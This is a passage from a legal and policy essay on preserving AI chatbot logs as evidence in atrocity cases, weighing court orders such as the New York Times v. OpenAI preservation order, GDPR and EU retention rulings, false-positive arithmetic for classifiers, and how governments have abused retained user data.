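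The defense has less power than the prosecution to get that copy. At the ICC, it can ask the judges to request a state's cooperation, but it can't compel an American company. In *Facebook v. Wint* (2019), the highest local court in Washington, D.C. held that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a criminal defendant's subpoena. If the Act covers chatbots, prosecutors could get a commander's chats with a warrant, but the officer, who says the commander wrote the script, could not get them with a subpoena. The officer could consent to the release of his or her own chats, if the company still had them.

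## What retention costs users' privacy

Preserving the media officer's whole account would also preserve anything the officer told the chatbot about family, health or colleagues. Blanket retention would preserve every user's private conversations in the same way. It has been tried on AI chats at large scale only once, as a result of a copyright lawsuit.

### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI on its articles, and other publishers followed. The publishers also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced articles for people who had not paid for them, and wanted users' chats as proof. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep every chat, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the ones users had deleted. By May 13 OpenAI had not said whether it would. In her *Order* (Wang, 2025), she told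 OpenAI to save, and store separately, all "output log data" that it would normally have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The preservation order covered people whom nobody suspected of anything, so in practice it worked as blanket retention. It applied to deleted and temporary chats on ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to prompts and outputs sent through the API. According to OpenAI, it exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. Consumers therefore lost their privacy terms, while large institutions mostly kept the ones they had negotiated.

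The publishers argued that someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the chat afterwards, so a sample of the surviving chats would understate how often this happened. Three days after the first order, Wang issued a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) refusing to narrow it, partly because OpenAI had not answered this concern. Judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

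In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that nobody had produced evidence of such deletions. It added that tens of billions of chats were already available to sample, and that by the publishers' own estimate at least 99.994 percent of the additional data would be irrelevant. Its best argument was that the order also covered API customers, who cannot delete individual log entries and so could not have deleted any to hide what they had done. The publishers' theory would be more convincing in an atrocity case, because the media officer has a much stronger reason to delete a chat than someone who read a newspaper for free.

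It is hard to tell what the order cost because the public version of OpenAI's court filing redacts the sums. OpenAI told the court that full compliance would take months of engineering work, but it started saving the text of chats within days, so the basic step was evidently possible. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers later claimed Microsoft had preserved its Copilot chats without apparent trouble.

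Wang and Stein had refused three times to lift the order, which ended only when the two sides made a deal. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save new data as of September 26, 2025, after 136 days. The company no longer had to keep data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It still had to keep everything else it had already saved, with no end date, and to keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains, wherever the users were.

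In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe this as a move from blanket to targeted preservation. They advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. With these controls, a provider could preserve the media officer's account without changing anyone else's deletion schedule.

### Twenty million conversations

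The publishers also wanted to see chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked the court for 120 million, and accepted 20 million, drawn at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill points out, so it did not come from the data saved under the May order.

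OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025 Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the chats, or 200 to 1,200, to be relevant.

Stein upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. Chats unrelated to news could also matter, because they might support OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair. He distinguished an earlier case about secret wiretaps, reasoning that ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. That distinction is less convincing for someone who deleted a chat after the company promised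 to erase it.

Removing personal details from chats is difficult because, according to The Decoder, chats have no fixed structure, often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. OpenAI at first removed too much from its ChatGPT discovery logs. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less. An atrocity case would make this harder, because the names and places that a privacy team would remove are often the linkage evidence a prosecutor needs.

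In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total to 108 million, more than five times the sample the two sides had agreed on. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of chats or made them unsearchable, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). The court had still not ruled on the main copyright questions in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

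A complete archive can still be hard to search. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old chats and can search only limited metadata, such as the date, until it unpacks them. A lawyer for some of the newspapers accuses the company of misrepresenting what it can search, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI's description is right, an investigator who knew only a phrase from a radio broadcast might have to ask the company to unpack billions of conversations. Trigger-based preservation avoids this problem because the provider already knows which account it banned.

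### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes nearly the opposite approach to the May order. Its data minimization rule, which the Berkeley Protocol adapts for investigators, also binds companies. Its storage limitation rule lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the stated purpose requires, without setting a number of days. A provider could more easily justify keeping one banned user's chats for two years, to stop that person from returning, than keeping everyone's chats in case a court wants them.

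Users can demand that a provider erase their data, for instance when it no longer needs the data. The provider can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if the data is necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims." The regulation doesn't specify whose claims, so this exception might cover a future genocide case. But the EU's data protection authorities interpret the same words, in the rules on sending data abroad, as not covering the mere possibility of future proceedings. If they interpret the erasure rule the same way, a provider could refuse the officer's request once an investigation had begun, but perhaps not on the day of the ban.

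The provider also needs a legal basis for preserving the data in the first place. Three are plausible.

- A legal obligation is the safest basis, but it must come from EU or national law. A European Preservation Order would count. A New York judge's order or a letter from a UN investigative mechanism would not.
- Legitimate interests allow a company to weigh its own or somebody else's interest in the data against the user's rights. This could justify preserving one account that a reviewer had banned for inciting violence, but hardly everyone's. The user can object, and the company then needs compelling reasons or a connection to legal claims.
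- A task in the public interest would describe the purpose well, but it also needs a basis in EU or national law, and there seems to be none for AI records in atrocity cases.

The GDPR adds stricter rules for data about ethnicity, religion, politics and health, all of which the officer's list might reveal. It also limits who may process data about criminal offenses. A provider's file of users suspected of incitement to genocide could violate that limit unless a law authorized it. If European legislators want providers to preserve such records, they should say so in a statute instead of relying on companies' goodwill.

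The GDPR may not apply to the officer, who signed up outside Europe with an American company. It did apply to the Europeans whose deleted chats OpenAI kept in 2025. As a defendant, OpenAI could invoke the exception for legal claims, but it would have struggled to show that it needed all those chats for its defense. No European regulator appears to have ruled on this before the October agreement released the data. The rules may also change. EU institutions were still negotiating amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, when Berjon published *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* in late September 2026.

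### The EU court's rulings on telephone and internet data

European governments have tried blanket retention with telephone and internet companies. A 2006 directive made the companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that national governments could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of such data either, even to fight serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it set out what retention governments may require.

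| Measure | Whose data | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General retention of traffic and location data | Everyone's | Countering a serious and genuine threat to national security, for a limited time |
| General retention of IP addresses | Everyone's | Fighting serious crime, for a limited time |
| Targeted retention | People or places chosen by objective criteria | Fighting serious crime |
| Rapid preservation | Specified data the company already has | Fighting serious crime, with court review |

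A shorter retention period does not make a general duty to retain data lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten. The Court has been much more willing to allow rapid preservation. In another 2022 case, which arose from a murder in Ireland, it said authorities could order preservation from the first stage of an investigation and include data about people other than the suspect, such as the victim.

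These rulings mainly concern telecommunications companies, and a chatbot probably isn't one under EU law. But in *La Quadrature du Net* the Court also interpreted the GDPR as ruling out general retention duties for hosting services. AI chats are also more sensitive than the data in those cases, because prompts and outputs are content. When the Court struck down the 2006 directive, it noted that the directive at least did not let authorities learn what people had said. An EU law requiring providers to keep everyone's chats would therefore probably fail, though no court has decided this. A duty to preserve the officer's account after a ban looks much more like rapid preservation, especially if a court could review it.

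The Court may soon relax its position on non-content data. Belgium lost two retention laws after EU rulings and passed a third in 2022. On September 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, proposed allowing general retention of traffic and location data if companies kept the categories so strictly separate that nobody could combine them to reconstruct someone's life. He still found that several of the Belgian rules went too far, according to the Court of Justice's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges. Separating the data would also do little to protect privacy in chats, because a single conversation can reveal someone's illness, religion and address.

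Berthélémy and Lund (2026), writing for two digital-rights groups in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet*, fear that the opinion will help the European Commission's plans for new retention rules. The Commission consulted the public on EU-wide rules in 2025, but Berthélémy and Lund still described them as plans on November 20, 2026, and no new EU retention law is in force. They also argue that Belgium's retention by geographical area is targeted only in name, because the government's criteria cover almost the whole country. A badly drafted trigger for keeping AI records could be too broad in the same way. For example, a trigger set off by any violent word would cover a large share of users.

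### Who has the most to lose

Survivors of domestic violence ask chatbots how to get a restraining order or whether an abuser can see their phone records. Torek (2025) explains in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* that advocates often advise survivors not to leave digital traces, but the May order kept chats that survivors had tried to delete. An opponent in a custody case could try to use these chats to attack a survivor's credibility. American law requires federally funded victim services to keep clients' details confidential, but those rules do not normally cover general chatbots.

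The same gap affects patients and people with legal problems. The US health privacy law applies to hospitals and insurers, so it doesn't protect what someone tells ChatGPT about their symptoms at home. Torek thinks attorney-client privilege is unlikely to protect a conversation with a chatbot either. Willison recounts in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to the order by proposing an "AI privilege," so that talking to an AI would be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. A privilege without exceptions would also protect the media officer. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for clients who seek help with a crime, and an AI privilege would need one too.

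A journalist who asks a chatbot to summarize interview notes may reveal a source. The Times evidently understood this risk. According to OpenAI's November filing, the newspaper claimed reporters' privilege over logs from an AI tool called ChatExplorer while demanding other people's chats.

Atrocity investigators have a similar problem. Suppose an analyst pastes a witness statement and a transcript of the officer's broadcast into a chatbot for translation. A safety classifier could easily flag the call to kill, and an automatic rule would then preserve the witness's name and village along with it. Someone who later obtained the record might find the witness. Investigators could avoid this by using a model on their own computers or a service with zero data retention. Providers should also have a way to lift the hold on records they preserved by mistake.

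### Chilling effects and leaks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the May order could discourage people from using chatbots for beneficial purposes. This is plausible, but EFF offered no data. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, so people did not obviously leave in large numbers, but that total doesn't show whether some users stopped asking about abortion, debt or their immigration status.

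Evidence from older technologies suggests that people avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013. In a 2008 German survey, about half of respondents said that data retention would deter them from contacting a drug counselor, therapist or marriage counselor by phone or email. Neither study gives a reliable estimate for chatbots. Opponents of retention commissioned the survey, which asked people to predict their own behavior. The Wikipedia study measured actual behavior, but it concerned government surveillance, which probably frightens people more than a company's archive does.

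Chats have already leaked. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password, with more than a million log lines that included chat histories. In a third case, ChatGPT users had ticked a box that made their shared chats searchable, so the exposure was not a breach. Field (2025) reported that people in those chats seemed to confess to crimes and share trade secrets, and OpenAI removed the option.

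OpenAI said that it stored the data from the May order separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could see it. Torek worries that separate storage may make such logs more vulnerable to breaches or misuse by staff. Separate storage could make logs more or less secure, depending on how well a company runs the archive. An archive for atrocity cases might have to stay secure for decades.

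### How many innocent users a classifier would flag

Trigger-based preservation would affect far fewer people than blanket retention, but the number depends on the trigger. Suppose a law required providers to preserve every account that a safety classifier flagged for helping with atrocities. No published error rate for such a classifier seems to exist, so this calculation uses invented ones:

- The provider has 800 million users and screens each one once.
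- One user in a million really is helping with an atrocity, which makes 800 people.
- The classifier catches 90 percent of them, or 720.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 800,000 people.

The provider would preserve about 1,100 innocent users' accounts for each real case. In general, if p is the share of guilty users, s the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent users it wrongly flags, the number of innocent users per real case is

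f(1 − p) / (s × p)

The table shows how this changes with the error rate and with the number of guilty users.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Innocent per real case, if 1 user in 1,000,000 is guilty | If 1 in 100,000 is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11,100 | about 1,110 |
| 0.1% | about 1,110 | about 111 |
| 0.01% | about 111 | about 11 |

Wrongly flagged users outnumber real cases in every row because so few people commit these crimes. Screening each message instead of each user would produce more false flags. With a 0.1 percent error rate, an innocent user who sent 100 messages would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. EFF put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at more than a billion messages a day, which at the same error rate would mean about a million false flags daily.

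Human review greatly reduces the number of innocent users whose records are kept. Suppose reviewers clear 99 percent of the false flags and confirm 90 percent of the real cases. The provider would then preserve about 8,000 innocent accounts and 648 guilty ones, or roughly 12 innocent users per real case. At ten minutes per account, the reviews would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for around 75 people. A large AI company could afford that, but a small one with proportionally fewer users would still need reviewers who understand the relevant languages and conflicts.

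These figures are a good reason not to let a classifier's flag alone trigger long-term preservation. A ban after human review is a much better trigger, perhaps with a short automatic hold to give the reviewer time. The figures do not support blanket retention, which would keep the chats of all 800 million people. Preserving an innocent user's account is less harmful than disclosing it, as long as the law keeps those steps separate.

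Classifiers would most often wrongly flag people with innocent reasons to write about violence, including survivors and human rights investigators. They may also make more mistakes in languages with little training data, so members of a persecuted minority who write in such a language could be among the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

### What deletion costs victims

Advocates for accountability can answer that deletion also violates people's rights. Under the UN General Assembly's 2005 principles on remedies, victims of serious human rights violations have a right to access to justice, reparation and relevant information about what happened. If the provider deletes the media officer's chats, the families of the dead may never learn who put their relatives on the list. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument about videos that platforms remove.

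The European Court of Human Rights accepted part of this reasoning in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). Someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. The internet provider knew whose connection had been used but refused to tell the police, and Finnish law at the time did not allow a court to order it to. The judges held that Finland had violated the boy's right to respect for private life by putting confidentiality ahead of his protection. The case therefore set one person's privacy against another's, as would a case involving the people on the officer's list.

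The ruling supports identifying one suspect after a known offense, but not keeping everyone's messages. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the same court condemned a Russian law that required internet services to store all users' communications. Deletion may also protect victims, such as a survivor of domestic violence who deletes a chat.

The GDPR even lets people require a company to keep personal data about them that it no longer needs, if they need the data for a legal claim. Almost all other uses of the data are then blocked. A victim on the officer's list could invoke this rule where the GDPR applies, since the list is that person's data too. But they would first have to know that the list existed and which company had it, and the provider may be the only one who could tell them.

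## How governments can abuse retained logs

A government that can compel, bribe or hack a provider may be able to read any records the provider has preserved. Some governments would use the records to persecute critics or hide their own crimes. The best-documented cases come from email, social media and telephone companies, which hold much of the same account data as AI providers.

### Legal demands for a dissident's data

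In April 2004 Shi Tao, a newspaper editor in Changsha, China, took notes at a meeting about a classified document with instructions for the media on helping to prevent unrest around the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. That night he emailed the notes from a Yahoo China account to the editor of a pro-democracy website in New York. Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau demanded the account's registration details, login times, IP addresses and relevant emails. Yahoo's Beijing staff complied the same day, as MacKinnon (2007) recounts in *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility*. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison after a two-hour trial.

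CECC's *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence in Shi Tao* (2005), a notice from the US commission that monitors human rights in China, reports that the verdict against Shi cited Yahoo's data, which tied an IP address at 11:32 p.m. on April 20 to a telephone line at the newspaper's office. A war crimes prosecutor would want the same kind of linking evidence about the media officer. The court also had Shi's notebook and a check from the New York editor, so it might have convicted him without Yahoo's help. MacKinnon identifies three other Chinese dissidents whose verdicts cited Yahoo's data.

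Yahoo's co-founder, Jerry Yang, said in 2005 that the company had to follow local law and did not know why the authorities wanted the information. But the notice to Yahoo, which became public in 2007, listed the suspected offense as illegally giving state secrets to foreign entities, so someone at Yahoo could have recognized that the case was political. MacKinnon, though, found no convincing evidence that the Beijing staff could have refused without serious consequences for themselves.

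### Employees who work for a state

A government that expects a company to refuse its requests for data can recruit one of the company's employees. US prosecutors alleged that Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, in 2014 and 2015. According to the criminal complaint, Alzabarah, an engineer whose job did not require access to users' private information, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts.

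Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him, and never stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that his trial belonged in Washington state rather than California, because he was in Washington when he gave investigators false documents, according to Law360's *Justices Reject Feds' Venue Theory In Twitter Spying Case*. The ruling did not cast doubt on what the two men had looked up.

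The harm to users is harder to trace. In 2021, a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who ran an anonymous satirical account, to 20 years in prison. His family believes the Twitter infiltration exposed him, but nobody has proved it. An archive of misuse records would be an even better target for governments recruiting insiders, since it would gather the most sensitive conversations in one place.

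### Records that pass to a new regime

The Norwegian company Telenor ran one of Myanmar's largest mobile networks when the army seized power in February 2021. The military government demanded customers' data, and in March 2022 Telenor sold the business along with the records of about 18 million customers. The buyer's local partner had business links to the army. Hundreds of civil society groups had filed a complaint against the sale with Norway's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business. They opposed it because the records could reveal whom activists had called and where they had been. Telenor argued that deleting the records would break local law and endanger its employees.

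The Dutch government recorded people's religion in population registers for ordinary administration. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it took over the registers, and officials used them to find Jews for deportation. Similarly, an AI provider could preserve records for a war crimes court and lose control of them to people who would use them for other purposes. Records kept for 20 years will also outlast several governments in the provider's own country, any of which could change the rules on access.

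### Hacking

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It believed they had reached only two accounts, where they saw account information and subject lines but no message text. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the attackers had also entered a database of US court orders for surveillance of Gmail users. In 2024 the FBI said that hackers linked to China had copied information held by American telephone companies about people whom US authorities were lawfully monitoring.

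An AI provider's list of preserved accounts could be just as revealing, even if the chats stayed encrypted. If the armed group's allies saw the media officer's account on the list, they would know someone suspected the officer and might warn the rest of the press office. The institution that receives the evidence is also a target. The ICC described a 2023 attack on its systems as espionage.

Victims of state hacking may be able to sue. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that Bahrain has no immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware surveillance in Britain, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Pundyk, 2026). The dissidents allege that Bahrain hacked their laptops, and courts might treat a theft from a company's server differently. In the United States, where many AI providers store their data, a federal appeals court dismissed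 a similar suit against Ethiopia in 2017 because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad.

### Laws that require local storage

Data-localization laws require companies to store people's data within the country. These laws put the data within reach of local police, though governments usually justify them by citing privacy or security. In 2018, after China tightened its rules, Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province and began storing the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities could then demand the data through their own courts instead of American ones.

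Yahoo had chosen to put its Chinese users in a similar position. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner cleared the company's Hong Kong arm of breaking local privacy law in Shi's case. MacKinnon (2007) replied in *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner clears Yahoo! HK in Shi Tao case* that Yahoo was still responsible because it had chosen to host its email service in China. AI providers also decide where to store chats years before any particular demand, and by the time one arrives, refusing it may no longer keep the data safe.

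### How often governments ask AI companies for data

The main AI companies count the requests they receive every six months. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and earlier reports, and from Anthropic's reports.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
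| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half, which is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Emergency requests deserve suspicion because they usually reach a company without a judge's approval, and Saudi Arabia had used them at Twitter.

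In that half-year, Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. Neither company's report for the period breaks down the requests by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many came from governments that jail their critics. The totals also exclude US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

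### Reverse prompt warrants

All the demands described so far concern a known person or account. Under a reverse prompt warrant, the government supplies a prompt and the provider has to identify everyone who entered it.

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data followed a 2025 chat between an undercover US agent and the unidentified administrator of several websites for child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, including one that imagined Sherlock Holmes meeting Q, a character from *Star Trek*. These had nothing to do with the crime, but the agent used them to describe the account in a warrant application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The warrant demanded the user's name, login details, session history and IP addresses for April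 2025, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet.

The warrant discussed in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) sought the one account that had entered a particular prompt and received particular long answers. It was therefore very unlikely to expose anyone else, even other people who had written about Sherlock Holmes. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited but expects broader ones. If OpenAI could find one account this way, it could presumably also list every account that had entered a common question. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, but a judge could order it to disclose more than the policy allows.

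The closest precedent is the geofence warrant, which police use to demand data on every phone that was near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn notes that after Google began to comply with these warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. In 2025 Google moved location histories onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia used a geofence warrant to obtain anonymized data on the phones within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. They narrowed the list in two stages and got identifying information for three people, including Okello Chatrie. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held on June 29, 2026, that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Court rejected the government's argument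 that people lose their privacy in data they let a company collect, and compared a location history to a personal journal and to emails and documents stored on Google's servers.

Six justices agreed on the result, one of them for separate reasons. The decision should help chatbot users, because a prompt is at least as much like a journal entry as a list of places is. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Constitution can now protect prompts even though a company holds them. They draw two questions from the opinion: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether users shared it because they wanted the company to have it. The second is less clear for a chatbot, because users do want the company's system to read their prompts. But they hardly intend the company's employees to read them, let alone the police.

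The Court left the warrant's validity to a lower court and gave no hint about searches for everyone who typed certain words, according to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*. One federal appeals court has banned all geofence warrants as general warrants, meaning open-ended permission to search. Colorado's highest court treats Google searches as private, but Pennsylvania's does not, according to NACDL, the association of American criminal defense lawyers.

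At the hearing in *Chatrie*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a middle position that would require probable cause to believe everyone in the group could provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. The Sherlock Holmes warrant would easily meet that standard, but a demand for data on everyone who had asked about an abortion clinic would not.

Atrocity investigators might also want a reverse search. Someone with only a recording of the officer's broadcast could ask a provider to find whoever generated its most distinctive sentence. The same search would also find journalists who pasted in the transcript for translation and human rights workers who asked what a slur meant. If the government behind the killings ran the search, it would most want to find those people. Providers could reduce the danger by storing preserved accounts so that staff can retrieve one by name but cannot search the text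 of them all. Honest investigators would then need another way to identify the account.

*Chatrie* may do little to protect people outside the United States. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from an American search. Courts have not settled how far it protects a foreigner's chats on an American server.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

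The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime treaty in December 2024 after a process Russia started. About 70 states signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and few states had ratified it by early 2026.

Each member would have to let its authorities order a company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days, renewable if national law allows. The authorities could require the company to keep the order secret. They could also order people in the country to hand over stored data, and companies offering services there to hand over subscriber information. Members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Genocide qualifies, so a prosecutor in a country outside the Budapest Convention could use this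 treaty to have the media officer's account preserved.

The charge against Shi Tao would qualify too, since he received ten years. The main objection to the treaty is that many governments punish criticism, blasphemy or same-sex relationships with sentences above the four-year threshold. David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression, called the treaty a Trojan horse for transnational repression. ARTICLE 19, a free speech organization that campaigned against the treaty, cites his description in its *Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025).

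The treaty does contain safeguards. One article rules out reading it as permission to suppress human rights. A state may refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, among other things. It may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. But neither ground requires a state to refuse, so a friendly government could choose to help. Domestic safeguards, such as review by a judge, depend largely on each country's law. The treaty therefore protects people least where both governments are repressive, and a provider with offices in either country could face an order.

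### What rights groups asked of the ICC prosecutor

Three submissions in May 2025 called on the ICC's prosecutor to strengthen the draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes. All three supported prosecuting such crimes but raised concerns that the prosecutor's cooperation with national police could make laws used against journalists and activists seem more legitimate.

Human Rights Watch's *Comments on the International Criminal Court Office of the Prosecutor* (2025) asked the office to stop offering help with ordinary cybercrime. It also asked the prosecutor to promise not to use evidence from mass surveillance, commercial spyware or broken encryption, and not to ask companies to identify users without a judge's prior approval. *Joint Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025), by the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales and the Electronic Frontier Foundation,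 made similar requests. It added that authorities should notify users, afterwards if necessary, and that an independent body with access to classified material should oversee the prosecutor's investigative powers.

Requiring a judge's prior approval would slow voluntary help from AI companies, but no evidence need be lost if a company can preserve the account while the judge decides. It is harder to decide when to notify the account holder. An early warning could help the media officer threaten witnesses, but it could also give a falsely accused activist time to go to court. Waiting until the danger has passed protects the investigation, but the notice then comes too late to stop a disclosure.

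The groups disagreed about how strongly the policy should address technology companies' liability. Human Rights Watch wanted it to discuss when employees could be criminally responsible, and ARTICLE 19 wanted it to put companies on notice of their legal risks. Derechos Digitales and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that liability for routine operations would push platforms to delete more. They pointed to YouTube's extremism filter, which in 2017 and 2018 removed more than 206,000 videos of the Syrian conflict, including at least 381 that researchers had already verified as showing airstrikes on hospitals. An AI company that feared prosecution over its users' crimes would have a similar reason to keep fewer logs.

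ARTICLE 19 also asked the prosecutor to drop any suggestion that "disinformation campaigns" could count as offenses against the court. It argued that the concept is so broad that it covers protected speech and could be confused with criticism of the court.

The prosecutor's final policy of December 2025 leaves the court's jurisdiction unchanged, as the groups had wanted, and still covers offenses against the administration of justice. Even strict privacy rules in such a policy would bind only the prosecutor's office, while national police do most of the collecting under their own laws.

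### When the perpetrator demands the log

Suppose the armed group wins the war and the media officer becomes minister of information. The new government officially asks the provider for all accounts used to discuss the broadcasts, which it now calls enemy propaganda. It may want to find the people who documented the killings. It may also want to learn whether the provider still has the officer's chats.

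Even if the SCA covers chatbots, it would stop this government from getting only the chats, not the login history, and an IP address was enough to lead Chinese police to Shi Tao's newspaper. The company's own policy may be the only obstacle. OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose data to governments only in an emergency or under valid legal process "consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms." This standard is sensible, and the minister's request should fail it. However, a company can change its policy, and its employees would have to recognize an abusive request that looked like an ordinary criminal case.

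A government can also threaten the company's local staff. *The Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to remove an opposition voting app or go to prison. Google removed it. The new minister could use the same method to have an account deleted. A provider can protect its staff by ensuring that nobody in the country can read or delete preserved records, and by saying so publicly.

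Destroying evidence may be easier than obtaining it. The officer could delete the account or invoke a right to erasure. If a ministry was the customer, it could remove its own files, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did after press coverage of its use of Microsoft's cloud. A preservation duty would help because it would override the customer's wishes. The provider should also keep the government's request, which could later be evidence of an attempt to find witnesses or obstruct justice.

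Lawmakers could forbid disclosure to any government under investigation for atrocities, for instance by the ICC or a UN mechanism. That ban would have covered Myanmar by late 2018, but not in August 2017, when the killings began and its army most needed to know who was talking. Some governments also commit atrocities while legitimately investigating crimes by their enemies. In these cases, having a judge outside the country consider each request and the likely danger to the people it names would work better than using a list of banned states.

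### Which safeguards help

| Route | Useful safeguards | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Legal demand | A judge outside the demanding state; notice to the user | Threats against local staff |
| Employee working for a state | Two-person approval; a log of every access | Staff who have approval can still leak what they see |
| New owner or regime | Storage abroad; deletion or removal before a sale | A change of government in the provider's home country |
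| Hacking | Encryption; keeping few records | Flaws nobody has found yet |
| Localization law | Refusing to store chats in the country | The government may block the service |
| Reverse prompt warrant | Limits to a distinctive prompt; no search across all users | Courts have not yet set the limits |

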